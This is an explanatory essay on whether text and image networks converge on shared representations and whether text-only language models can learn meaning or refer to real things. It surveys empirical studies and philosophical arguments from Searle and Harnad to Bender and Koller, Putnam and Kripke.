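The fraction is how many times more likely a becomes when b is nearby. The events determine these probabilities, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on sentences should learn the same similarities. In a small real example, Huh and colleagues worked out a layout of colours from how often colours appear together in photographs, and it roughly matched the layout in language models.

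Real pictures and sentences don't meet the argument's conditions. Huh and colleagues doubt that words can fully convey a total solar eclipse or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

Some supporters of training on language alone nevertheless took the hypothesis to show that text is enough, according to *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026). They reasoned that if every kind of data leads to the same representation, developers may as well use the most convenient kind. The same reasoning would justify training on images alone. Huh and colleagues expected images to improve language models and warned that some routes to the shared representation could be much less efficient than others. But they inferred that language models would gain "some notion of grounding in the visual domain" without any paired images and text.

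"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that the highest agreement between language and vision models was only 0.16, where 1 is perfect. The paper leaves open whether the gap between that score and 1 is noise or a real difference between the networks.

### From a thousand pictures to 15 million

In a set of 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. A photograph of a car might have only a few other vehicles to match, and both networks will pick those because nothing else is closer. With millions of pictures, the image network can find cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions that name the same model of car, so their choices no longer agree even though both are sensible.

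Koepke and colleagues tested this by enlarging the set:

| Items to choose neighbours from | Agreement at ten neighbours | Agreement at one neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged sets, so enlarging a set doesn't by itself destroy agreement. A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, but two networks with the same representation would match at every level of detail.

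Agreement held steady when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set, at 1% of all items. In a set of 15 million, that means 150,000 neighbours, so the score mostly measures whether the networks group items into the same broad categories. In a set of a million, better language models matched the image network more closely when the comparison used 1% of the items, but not when it used ten neighbours.

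The captions might have left out details. To check, Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for pictures in ImageNet, a collection sorted into categories such as breeds of dog. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. The researchers then correlated the distances between items in one network with the distances between the same items in another. For the average positions of categories, the correlation between text and image networks was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of image networks. For individual pictures across the whole collection, agreement between text and image networks was only 51% to 58% of the agreement between image networks.

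Koepke and colleagues conclude that language and image networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently. One of their results fits this conclusion less well. Within a single category, agreement between language and image networks was 77% to 85% of the agreement between image networks, so a language model given a good caption captures a fair amount of how one dog picture differs from another.

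### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked how similar two networks would look if they had nothing in common. Chance similarity matters most for global scores, which compare the whole pattern of similarities at once. With n items and d numbers in each representation, the global score of two unrelated networks rises roughly with d/n, so wider networks look more alike. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck.

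Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the right pictures, then find the best match again. Many shuffles give a threshold τ that chance alone rarely exceeds. If s is the real score and 1 is the maximum, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.5.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of language and image networks. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, a widely used global score, but stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are neighbours. The distances between neighbours didn't match, even when they compared only nearby items.

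Koepke and colleagues think the word "local" is misleading here. Gröger and colleagues also used ten neighbours out of 1,024, about 1% of the set, and at that level agreement is mostly about broad categories. On this reading, the agreement that survived the correction is the same coarse overlap that remains in the larger sets. Shuffling can't rule this out, because it tests whether agreement exceeds chance, not how detailed it is.

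*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these comparisons used scores that differ in two ways at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on how similar the items are. To separate the two differences, the paper introduces a global score that ignores distances. For each network, it joins all the items in a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length, and then calculates the share of links that the two trees have in common. Five pictures need four links, so two trees with three links in common would score 0.75.

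All 204 pairs scored above chance on this measure, and more capable models generally scored higher. You and colleagues conclude that agreement about which items are related extends beyond neighbourhoods. But the new score isn't fully independent of the old one, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its single nearest neighbour. This helps explain their correlation of 0.968. The study also used the 1,024 Wikipedia items, so it doesn't answer the objection about the size of the set.

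You and colleagues then gave a shared link less credit if its length differed between the networks, after adjusting for overall scale. At one setting, a link whose length differed by 5% kept about 61% of its credit, and the nearest-neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. Any stricter rule will lower the scores, but the stricter rules also flattened the improvement with model size, which is more informative. As models get larger, their representations become more alike in which things they place together, but it is much less clear that they become more alike in how far apart they place them.

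### Better captions and a different kind of training

Koepke and colleagues also measured ability with tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this to Wikipedia's short, noisy captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement with an image network and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 after a language model cut those descriptions to about a tenth of their length, so clear captions seem to matter more than long ones. Agreement had no significant correlation with scores on a test of school mathematics, where knowing what things look like is little help.

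With good captions, separately trained text and image networks scored above 0.3. CLIP scored lower, even though its text and image halves were trained together on matching pictures and captions, while two networks trained on the same kind of data scored about 0.5. These scores again compare each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items. They show that the trend continues in newer models at a coarse level, but they don't explain why the scores collapse in larger sets.

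The training method also affects what a network represents. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) studied networks that learn by giving similar representations to two related observations, while a second part of the training keeps the representations from all becoming the same. Two separate descriptions of one scene share the scene but not the wording, so a network trained on such pairs learns to ignore the wording. Next-token prediction pairs the start of a document with its continuation. These share an author and a style, so the network uses part of its representation to encode both.

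Balestriero and LeCun prove that, under ideal conditions, networks trained in the first way on different kinds of data learn the same representation, up to a rotation:

f<sub>m</sub>(g<sub>m</sub>(z)) = Q<sub>m</sub> h(z)

Here z is a state of the world, g<sub>m</sub> turns it into an observation of kind m, such as a picture or a sentence, and f<sub>m</sub> is the trained network. The representation h is the same for every kind of data, and only the rotation Q<sub>m</sub> differs. The proof requires each observation to identify the state completely, which a caption can't do.

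A text network of this type with 109 million weights reached an agreement of 0.184 on the Wikipedia items. The language model Qwen2.5-72B, about 660 times larger, reached 0.154. A model trained with next-token prediction on the same texts and the same number of samples reached about 0.11. Despite LeCun's doubts about text, this experiment suggests that the limitation lies more in next-token prediction than in text itself.

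This isn't a clean test of text alone, however, because images shaped the text network's training even though it never processed one. The researchers grouped the descriptions by the picture they belonged to, and an image-captioning program had written two of the three descriptions of each picture.

### Similar representations, different reasoning

Two networks may represent a problem alike and then process it differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models with each other on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first tell whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

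The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true in mathematics. If similarity came from representing reality correctly, we would expect the models to be most alike on the problems they got right.

A probe that predicted whether one model's answers were correct was 66% accurate on other models, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the probe used changed no more than 5.5% of the answers, so the little information about correctness that the models shared had hardly any effect on their answers.

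The high scores should be interpreted cautiously because untrained networks with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, while trained ones had 0.612 in the same comparison. Much of the similarity may come from the networks' design. Usama and Chang didn't test image networks, but these could have the same gap between what a network represents and what it uses. For example, a text network and an image network might both represent an icy pavement as similar to a frozen pond, but only one might predict that somebody will slip.

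### Connecting pictures to a language model

Direct connections between networks test whether one can use what the other represents. Huh and colleagues describe an experiment from 2022 in which Merullo and colleagues joined an image network to a language model with a linear map:

y = Wx

Merullo and colleagues trained a map that turns vectors from an image network into vectors that a language model can take as input, and left both networks frozen. The combined system could describe pictures and answer questions about them fairly well.

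Like a linear probe, a linear map is too simple to learn what a cat is. The image network must already separate cats from dogs, and the language model must already represent that difference. The map still needs pictures paired with text to learn which directions in the two models correspond. Huh and colleagues compare this to William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether a person born blind who gained sight could recognise shapes by looking. They expect the person to fail at first but learn quickly by matching new sights to shapes already known by touch, and they cite a study of children who gained sight and did learn quickly.

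Balestriero and LeCun used a similar link, a single rotation fitted on about 30,000 captioned pictures, to search for the right caption for each of 1,000 new pictures. Their best text network trained only on web descriptions ranked the right caption first 46% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. They also found a rotation without matched pairs, using only the arrangement of the items, and then sorted pictures into 100 categories. The right category was among the top five guesses 64% of the time. Koepke and colleagues caution that earlier successes of this kind also came from small sets of categories and don't extend to large, varied collections.

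A language model can even learn enough from text to produce useful pictures. Sharma and colleagues (2024), whose work Huh and colleagues describe, asked language models trained only on text to write programs that draw images. They then trained an image network on the drawings alone, and it learned to represent images reasonably well. The information about shapes and layouts in the drawings therefore came from text, including computer code.

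These results are compatible with the sharp drop in agreement between the networks when they are compared on 15 million pictures. Describing a photograph as "a cat on a sofa" requires the two networks to represent cats and sofas similarly, but they can do that and still differ on which of a thousand cats look most alike.

### What agreement would show about the world

If later text and image networks agreed perfectly, this would show that text contains enough information to recover how pictures resemble one another. It wouldn't by itself show that the shared arrangement represents the world accurately, because all these scores compare one network with another.

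Reporting bias affects photographs as well as writing, since people photograph weddings more often than washing-up. Cartoons and Christmas cards, and their captions, put penguins beside polar bears, although the animals live at opposite ends of the Earth. A network trained on text and a network trained on images could both learn this pairing and so agree. Koepke and colleagues think that overlapping internet data would be enough to produce the broad agreement they found. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, which could also make the systems resemble each other.

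Even if two models' representations matched perfectly, the match would not show what any particular representation is about. Landau and Keren explain why in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), using a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A network state that becomes active for dogs and for horses in poor light could represent "dog", with some errors, or "dog or badly lit horse". Finding the same pattern of activity in a second network would not settle which. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different kinds of data share a common structure but rejects the Platonic explanation for it.

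Agreement between text and image models can still be some evidence about the world, because text and photographs tend to contain different kinds of errors. A camera records the light that reaches it, whatever the photographer believes. For example, the myth that the Great Wall is visible from space doesn't make the wall appear in photographs taken from orbit. When umbrellas and wet streets appear together in both text and images, the simplest explanation is that people use umbrellas when it rains, and a shared misconception is unlikely.

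Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. If a language model groups cars by manufacturer and an image network groups them by the angle they were photographed from, both groupings may be accurate. Researchers have to check each network against actual cars to find out whether it is right about them. Pictures that nobody chose to take, such as frames from a fixed traffic camera, would partly help, because they would include the dull streets and half-hidden vehicles that photographers and caption writers leave out.

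## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

Researchers can check a network's representation of cars against actual cars because they already know what the word "car" refers to, but nobody has ever pointed out a car to a text-only model. According to several well-known arguments, such a model could never learn what its words mean, however much text it had.

### A room and a dictionary

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle made one of the best-known arguments about whether computers can understand language. He imagined sitting in a room with an English rule book while people outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He finds each string of shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. He seems fluent to the people outside, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by rules isn't enough for understanding,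 so a computer can't understand Chinese just by running a program.

Some critics reply that the whole room understands Chinese even though the man inside doesn't. Others would put the program in a robot with cameras and microphones. Searle rejected both replies. According to *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025), he thought the signals from a camera would reach the man as "just more Chinese", more shapes to look up. The paper treats Searle's argument as a challenge to explain how a system could understand if the part that handles the symbols doesn't. It also argues that Searle gave the man knowledge that a computer doesn't start with, since the man understands his instructions and knows that Chinese is a language whose symbols refer to things.

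Harnad's symbol grounding problem of 1990 is about learning. He asked how the meaning of symbols could be "intrinsic to the system, rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). His example is someone who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where looking up one string of unfamiliar characters only leads to more of them.

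Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Searle meant his argument to cover neural networks, whereas Harnad aimed his only at symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules. Harnad hoped that neural networks would be part of the solution. His original argument therefore doesn't apply directly to language models, although he now makes a similar one against them.

A dictionary becomes useful once the learner knows some of its words by other means. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) studies which words these must be by treating a dictionary as a network, in which each word links to the words it helps to define. A tiny dictionary shows how this works:

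| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| light | not dark |
| dark | not light |
| day | the light time |
| night | the dark time |
| time | days and nights |
| nightly | every night |

No other definition uses "nightly", so a learner doesn't have to know it in advance. Removing such words until none are left gives the grounding kernel, which here contains the other five words. A learner doesn't need all five, because someone who knows "light" and "time" can work out "dark", then "day" and "night", and finally "nightly". These two words are a minimum grounding set, the smallest set from which a learner can work out the rest using definitions.

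*Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) examines the size of this set in real dictionaries and how its words differ from the rest. Harnad writes in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* that the set may contain as few as 1,000 words, which are among those children learn earliest. So a person needs surprisingly little experience of the world to make a whole dictionary usable, but a learner with no grounded words can't use any of it.

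Harnad thinks language models are in this position. In his view, they have no grounded words, and only a robot that could act on things could acquire any. He says the models "cheat" by recombining text from people whose words are grounded. But he accepts that a model's definition can teach a person a new word, because only the person needs to know the words in the definition.

### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller brought the argument to language models. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, begin with two definitions. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between forms and what people use them for:

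M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to achieve by using them. The relation M consists of pairs (e, i), such as the sentence "Open the window!" and the wish that somebody open a particular window. Understanding means getting from e to i. A model trained only on form receives only the e from each pair, and Bender and Koller argue that it therefore has no way to learn the i.

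They illustrate this with a story in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

At first A doesn't notice, because she and B usually exchange small talk. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it repeats something B often said, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here because it can't connect her words to the objects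 around her.

Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears, so this part of the argument is weaker now. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas a language model's training text may include survival guides. Bender and Koller argued that more text would not solve the problem, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a learner can also generalise. Othello-GPT, which learned only from form, had a very low error rate on games outside its training data.

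The story also includes the claim that the octopus couldn't tell which object was the coconut if someone put a coconut, a rope and a mango in front of it. Good advice from the octopus wouldn't refute this. Knowing that "coconut" often occurs near "palm" wouldn't help, because the octopus couldn't pick out a palm either. Harnad's dictionary example has the same problem, with definitions instead of messages.

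Bender and Koller support their case with research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and babies in an English-speaking environment learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from a recording. These findings suggest that children need interaction with other people to learn language. They don't show that images would supply what text lacks, since television has images too. They also don't show what a very different learner could do with far more language than any child hears.

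### What can assertions teach?

Bender and Koller give a second example, in which a model learns from all the Java programs on the website GitHub. They argue that it couldn't learn what the programs do, because the code doesn't include their inputs and outputs. But they mention an exception. Programmers write unit tests, pieces of code that check whether other code works. A test might contain the lines

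x = 3
assert x == 3

where the second line asserts that x equals 3. Programmers usually write assertions that they expect to be true, so a learner could use them as clues to what the code means. Bender and Koller consider this a weak form of grounding.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, investigated how much a learner could get from such clues. They imagined one that can ask whether any two expressions, e and e′, have the same value in a context κ:

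ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if they do, and 0 if they don't

The learner can make any finite number of queries and must then produce a representation of each expression. It succeeds if another program can use these representations, without further queries, to tell for any context where two expressions are both valid whether they have the same value. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation.

They prove that emulation is possible for every language with strong transparency, which means that an expression has the same value wherever it is valid. Simple arithmetic has this property because 2+6 is always 8. The proof uses a slow but reliable method in which the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each has the same value as the target expression, and outputs the position of the first match. The expressions 2+6 and 5+3 both get the position of "8", so they have the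 same representation. The search always ends because the expression will at least match itself.

Variables break strong transparency, since x can be 3 in one program and 7 in another. Merrill and colleagues prove that emulation can then be impossible. In their example, the function leq() checks whether a number n is less than a secret number M, which may be infinite. Each program has its own n, and the learner has to find out in which programs leq() returns True.

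Suppose the learner asks about n = 1, 50 and 1,000, and the answer is yes each time. M could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001. Asking about larger numbers doesn't help, because M could always be one more than the largest number tried. The learner has to stop at some point, and its representation will then be wrong for one of the two possibilities.

This result is less damaging to language models than it may seem. If n can't exceed a million, about 20 well-chosen questions settle every case. Learners with grounding can also face the same difficulty. Someone who could run the programs but not look up M would learn from each run only whether n is less than M, which is the same thing an assertion reveals. The proof depends on learners being unable to check infinitely many cases, a limit that also applies to people.

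Natural language isn't strongly transparent. "I" refers to a different person when someone else uses it, and "that cat" depends on where the speaker is pointing. Merrill and colleagues' model leaves out dependence on things like pointing, because its values depend only on the surrounding text. The model also requires perfect performance, which people don't achieve. Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder to learn than their example but don't claim to have proved it.

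### Testing the theory on trained models

A proof about ideal learners doesn't show what an actual network learns. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested this with a small language of logic. Its sentences combine T (true) and F (false) using "and", "or" and "not". The researchers trained two networks on hundreds of millions of equations between sentences with the same value, such as

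(T and F) = (F or F)

One network had the design of GPT-2, which predicts the next token. The other had that of RoBERTa, which fills in missing tokens. T and F never appeared alone on either side of an equation, so the networks were never given a sentence's value directly. The researchers then made the language context-dependent by changing "not" so that it could also reverse the value of T or F elsewhere in a sentence. Guessing scores 50% on both of their tests:

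| Test | Network design | Transparent language | Context-dependent language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences have the same value? (simple probe) | GPT-2 | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| | RoBERTa | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Is a sentence true or false? (no probe) | GPT-2 | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| | RoBERTa | 95.4% | 50.4% |

The results support the theory that transparent languages are easier to learn, but the GPT-2 design still did well on the non-transparent language. Even for the transparent language, however, the probe's accuracy stayed at chance unless the training data included equations that set a sentence equal to itself, which are rare in ordinary text.

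Wu and colleagues also tested English. Yuri Gagarin was the first person in space, but a woman may want to meet Yuri Gagarin without wanting to meet the first person in space, because she may not know they are the same person. By contrast, a man who speaks Lao speaks the official language of Laos, whether or not he knows it is the official language. The researchers prove that a language with sentences like the one about Gagarin cannot be strongly transparent.

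Wu and colleagues trained probes to tell whether swapping a name for a description could change a sentence's truth. To stop the probes from merely looking for verbs like "wants", which allow such a change, they also put a verb that doesn't allow it in every sentence. Accuracy was 50.4% for the largest GPT-2 and 51.0% for the largest BERT, about the same as guessing. This doesn't establish a limit for larger models, since these are early ones and the researchers found signs that further training on labelled examples could teach the distinction.

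Bender and Koller wouldn't count even perfect emulation as learning meaning. Merrill and colleagues' learner gives 2+6 and 8 the same representation, but that representation is only a position in a list. It has learned which expressions have the same value, but not what that value is. Whether this amounts to learning meaning depends on whether meaning is anything more than such relations.

### Meaning as a role

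Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that Bender and Koller assume, but don't demonstrate, that reference is the key to meaning. "Justice" is meaningful even though nobody can point to it, and so is "perpetual motion machine", which can't refer to anything because no such machine is possible.

Their main example is a postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of gummed paper, but a country could issue stamps made of glass, stamps too small to see, or stamps bigger than a house for very large parcels. We would recognise all of these as stamps even if we had never considered them before. Roughly, something is a stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. The concept therefore depends on others, such as payment and delivery. When credit cards became a new form of payment, people knew straight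 away that they could buy stamps with them.

In philosophy, conceptual role theory holds that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. For example, we learn much of what "force" means from the equation F = ma, which relates force to mass and acceleration without defining any of the three separately.

If meaning is a conceptual role, a text-only model can learn at least some of it. People's concepts influence what they write, so Piantadosi and Hill think a network could infer the relations between those concepts from the text. Whether a particular model has done so depends on its internal states, and we can't tell just from knowing that it trained only on text. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like. But they compare it to people who lived before anyone discovered that water was H₂O, whose concept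 of water was incomplete but still meaningful.

Much of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence concerns which words have similar representations, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role theory traditionally requires more, including sensitivity to which conclusions follow from which statements. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts, but they support opposite conclusions about whether to touch the stove. Piantadosi and Hill also cite models' success at reasoning and answering questions, which is more relevant, though a model can sometimes succeed through shortcuts.

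*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that the theory doesn't apply to language models at all. Logical words such as "and" should be the theory's easiest case because they don't refer to things in the world, but the paper maintains that even "and" has no meaning when a language model produces it.

### Turning the board round

Piantadosi and Hill also suggest that the right relations between concepts let you determine what a word refers to. Othello provides a simple test. If we rotate the board 180 degrees in a collection of game records, A1 becomes H8 and C5 becomes F4. Every legal game remains legal, because the starting position looks the same and the rules treat all directions alike. If the games are random, the new records are also exactly as probable as the old ones.

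A network trained on these records could learn every relation between the squares, but not which corner of a physical board is A1. Two players on opposite sides of a table might each use "A1" for the corner nearest their left hand. Both could use the network's moves, and nothing in its training would make either player wrong.

The moves do rule out some arrangements. A quarter turn would put Black's starting discs where White's should be, which would make the recorded opening moves illegal. The moves therefore determine that A1 and H8 lie on the diagonal where the first player's discs start, but not which end of the diagonal each corner occupies.

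Wu and colleagues' logic language has a similar ambiguity. If we swap T with F and "and" with "or", the equation (T and F) = (F or F) becomes (F or T) = (T and T), which is also correct. This swap keeps every correct equation in the transparent language correct. So a network can get nearly all the answers right even though the equations don't determine whether "T" stands for truth or falsehood.

Extra information about how sentences relate can remove such ambiguities. "It is cold and wet" implies that it is cold, but "it is cold or wet" doesn't, so a learner that knows which sentences imply which can tell "and" from "or". However, it has to know that the relation is implication. If it knows only that some relation connects the sentences, it could read the relation backwards, as "is implied by", and the swapped meanings of "and" and "or" would fit again.

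Text as a whole has far more relations than Othello, so fewer relabellings preserve them all. For example, swapping "left" and "right" everywhere would keep most directions consistent, but the text would describe a world in which most people are left-handed. A learner that could watch people write would notice the mistake, but one with only the text would have nothing to check the text against.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we can know the structure of the physical world but not the nature of the things in it. Newman replied that knowing only the structure would tell us almost nothing except how many things there are.

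Suppose Ann is Beth's mother and Beth is Carol's mother. We can take any three spoons, number them, and define a relation that holds only from spoon 1 to spoon 2 and from spoon 2 to spoon 3. The spoons then have the same structure as the family. This works with any three objects, so if all we know about some objects is that some relation gives them this structure, we know only that there are three of them. In the same way, a language model's whole network of relations between words would fit any large enough collection of objects.

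The usual response is to allow only relations that really matter in the world, such as causing, being near or looking alike. No such relation connects the spoons as motherhood connects the family. This avoids Newman's result, but something must then connect the model's relations to those real ones, and relations between words can't do this by themselves. Piantadosi and Hill's claim that text supplies part of meaning is compatible with this objection, but their suggestion that the right relations determine reference can be true only if some of those relations extend beyond language.

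### Matching words to pictures

Anders Søgaard, who also worked on the study of Othello in seven language models, proposes a way to connect words to objects. According to the summary in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (Eichholtz, 2023), an AI system would match a language model's vectors for words to a vision model's vectors for objects. If "dog", "wolf" and "teapot" form the same pattern in the language model as pictures of dogs, wolves and teapots do in the vision model, the system could line up the two patterns to find which word belongs to which pictures.

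In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024) compared four families of language models with three types of vision model and found that the language models' representations partly converge towards the vision models'. How well a word matches depends partly on how common it is, how many meanings it has, and how widely the representations of the same thing are spread (dispersion).

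In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagined a model that learns from English text and a separate, large collection of photographs. Someone then shows it a photograph and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller considered this test absurdly unfair because nothing in the training links words to pictures.

But similar patterns in text and images could provide that link. Balestriero and LeCun aligned text and image representations without matched pairs, then sorted pictures into categories fairly well. This falls well short of counting jumping dogs, and images had influenced the training of their text network. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that unpaired text and pictures can't be connected even in principle.

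*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* goes further, arguing that language has enough relational structure to approximate sensory grounding, so meaning may not strictly require direct experience. It adds that an octopus with a camera could compute representations of its own pictures. But a camera would give the octopus access to something other than text, which Bender and Koller's story denies it. The matching results support the more limited conclusion that a learner with a good model of language may need very little help to connect it to pictures.

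### How much help is needed?

In Othello, a network that has learned all the relations between squares needs only one labelled square to identify the rest on a physical board. The four possible opening moves are C5, D6, E3 and F4, and each arrangement of the board that preserves the rules and the starting position puts C5 in a different one of these places. Pointing to C5 on the physical board therefore leaves only one possible arrangement.

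Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tried something similar with language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. They represented a small world as a grid of numbers, in which one number marked an object's position. The prompt gave a few grids with the right word for each, such as "left", and then asked for the word for a new grid. Some of the answers were words the examples hadn't included, such as "right". Other tests used compass directions, and colours written as amounts of red, green and blue.

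A model might pass because its training text already contained similar grids or colour codes with their names. To check this, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds. After a 90-degree turn, the examples might label a position "north" when it is normally east. Memorised pairs then give wrong answers, but the relations between directions stay the same, so a model that uses those relations can still work out where "south" is. In another control, the researchers assigned the words at random, which also destroyed the relations.

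The smaller models struggled with the task, but the largest GPT-3 model could name some directions and colours that weren't in the examples. It also did better in the rotated worlds than in the random ones, as we would expect if it was using relations it had learned from text. This fits the Othello example, in which a learner that already has the right structure needs only a few labels to connect all of it to something new.

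But the grids were themselves text. GPT-3 connected the word "left" to an arrangement of numbers, not to the left side of a room. Somebody also had to supply the first labels, so the experiment doesn't show that text alone is enough. It does suggest that text may leave out only a little about concepts as tightly organised as directions and colours. Text may leave out more about concepts such as "coconut" and "rope", since knowing which object is the coconut doesn't tell you which is the rope.

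### A divided field

A 2022 survey asked researchers in natural language processing whether they agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand natural language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 people who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022, *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*). Nobody seems to have published a newer poll on the same question.

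Nearly half the respondents rejected the statement, even though it required only that some possible model understand in some sense. They may have thought, like some of the sceptics Mitchell and Krakauer describe, that understanding a word such as "tickle" means connecting it to a sensation and not just to other words.

The answers also depend on what each respondent meant by "understand". *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that critics of language models often use the word as if it had only one meaning. According to the paper, text is obviously enough if understanding means knowing structure, and obviously not enough if it means being able to act in the world. Two respondents could therefore have agreed about everything a text-only model can learn and still given opposite answers.

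## Can a text-trained model's words refer to real things?

Reference is a narrower question than understanding. When a chatbot says that Lima is the capital of Peru, we can ask whether "Lima" stands for the actual city, as it would if a Peruvian said it, without deciding whether the chatbot understands anything. The answer depends on what makes anyone's words refer to things.

### Elms, beeches and Peano

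In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He thought of each as a large tree that loses its leaves in winter, so nothing in his head distinguished the two. Yet his word "elm" referred to elms, and if he had pointed at a beech and called it an elm, he would have been wrong. Putnam concluded that the word got its reference from the trees and from other speakers, including experts who can tell the trees apart. Philosophers call this view externalism because it makes reference depend partly on things outside the speaker's head.

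Saul Kripke had made a similar case for names in lectures in 1970. Many people's only belief about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, but Kripke pointed out that Richard Dedekind discovered them first. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's description, these people would be referring to Dedekind when they said "Peano". Kripke proposed instead that a causal chain links a name to its bearer. Peano's parents gave him his name, people who knew him used it in front of others, and it passed from speaker to speaker until it reached today's textbooks. A student who learns the name from a textbook refers to Peano because the chain leads back to him, even if her beliefs about him are wrong.

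Externalism weakens one part of the octopus argument. A text-only model couldn't pick out a coconut, but Putnam couldn't pick out an elm either, and his word "elm" still referred to elms. The cases differ somewhat, though, because Putnam had at least seen trees.

### Words with a history

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied externalism to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). According to Rhee's summary in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they argue that each string in a model's training data has a history of people using it to refer. If ants crossing a beach happened to leave tracks that spelled "Peano was Italian", nobody would have said anything about Peano. When a model outputs the same sentence, it does so partly because people writing about Peano used his name in the training data, so the model could be one more link in Kripke's chain. Rhee also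 describes a stronger version by Koch (2025), who argues that models inherit the reference of proper names and of "paradigm terms", roughly words such as "gold" that people tie to samples.

However, Kripke required each new speaker in the chain to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person she got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark lacks this intention, so he is no longer referring to the emperor when he uses it for his pet. If a language model has no intentions, the chain seems to break before it reaches the model's output.

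A defender can reply that this intention need only be minimal. A five-year-old who picks up the name of a dinosaur goes on using it as others do and accepts correction, without planning to agree with palaeontologists. Training gives a model something similar, since it makes the model less likely to use a word in ways that people don't. The objector can answer that conforming to other people's usage isn't the same as deferring to it, just as a watch set by the station clock agrees with the clock without intending to.

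Better evidence would come from cases where the same name is used for two different things. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her aardvark is called Napoleon and asks what Napoleon eats. If the chatbot answers "ants and termites", then talks about the emperor when she asks about Waterloo, it keeps track of whose use of the name it is following. That still isn't an intention, but it serves much of the purpose that intentions serve in Kripke's account.

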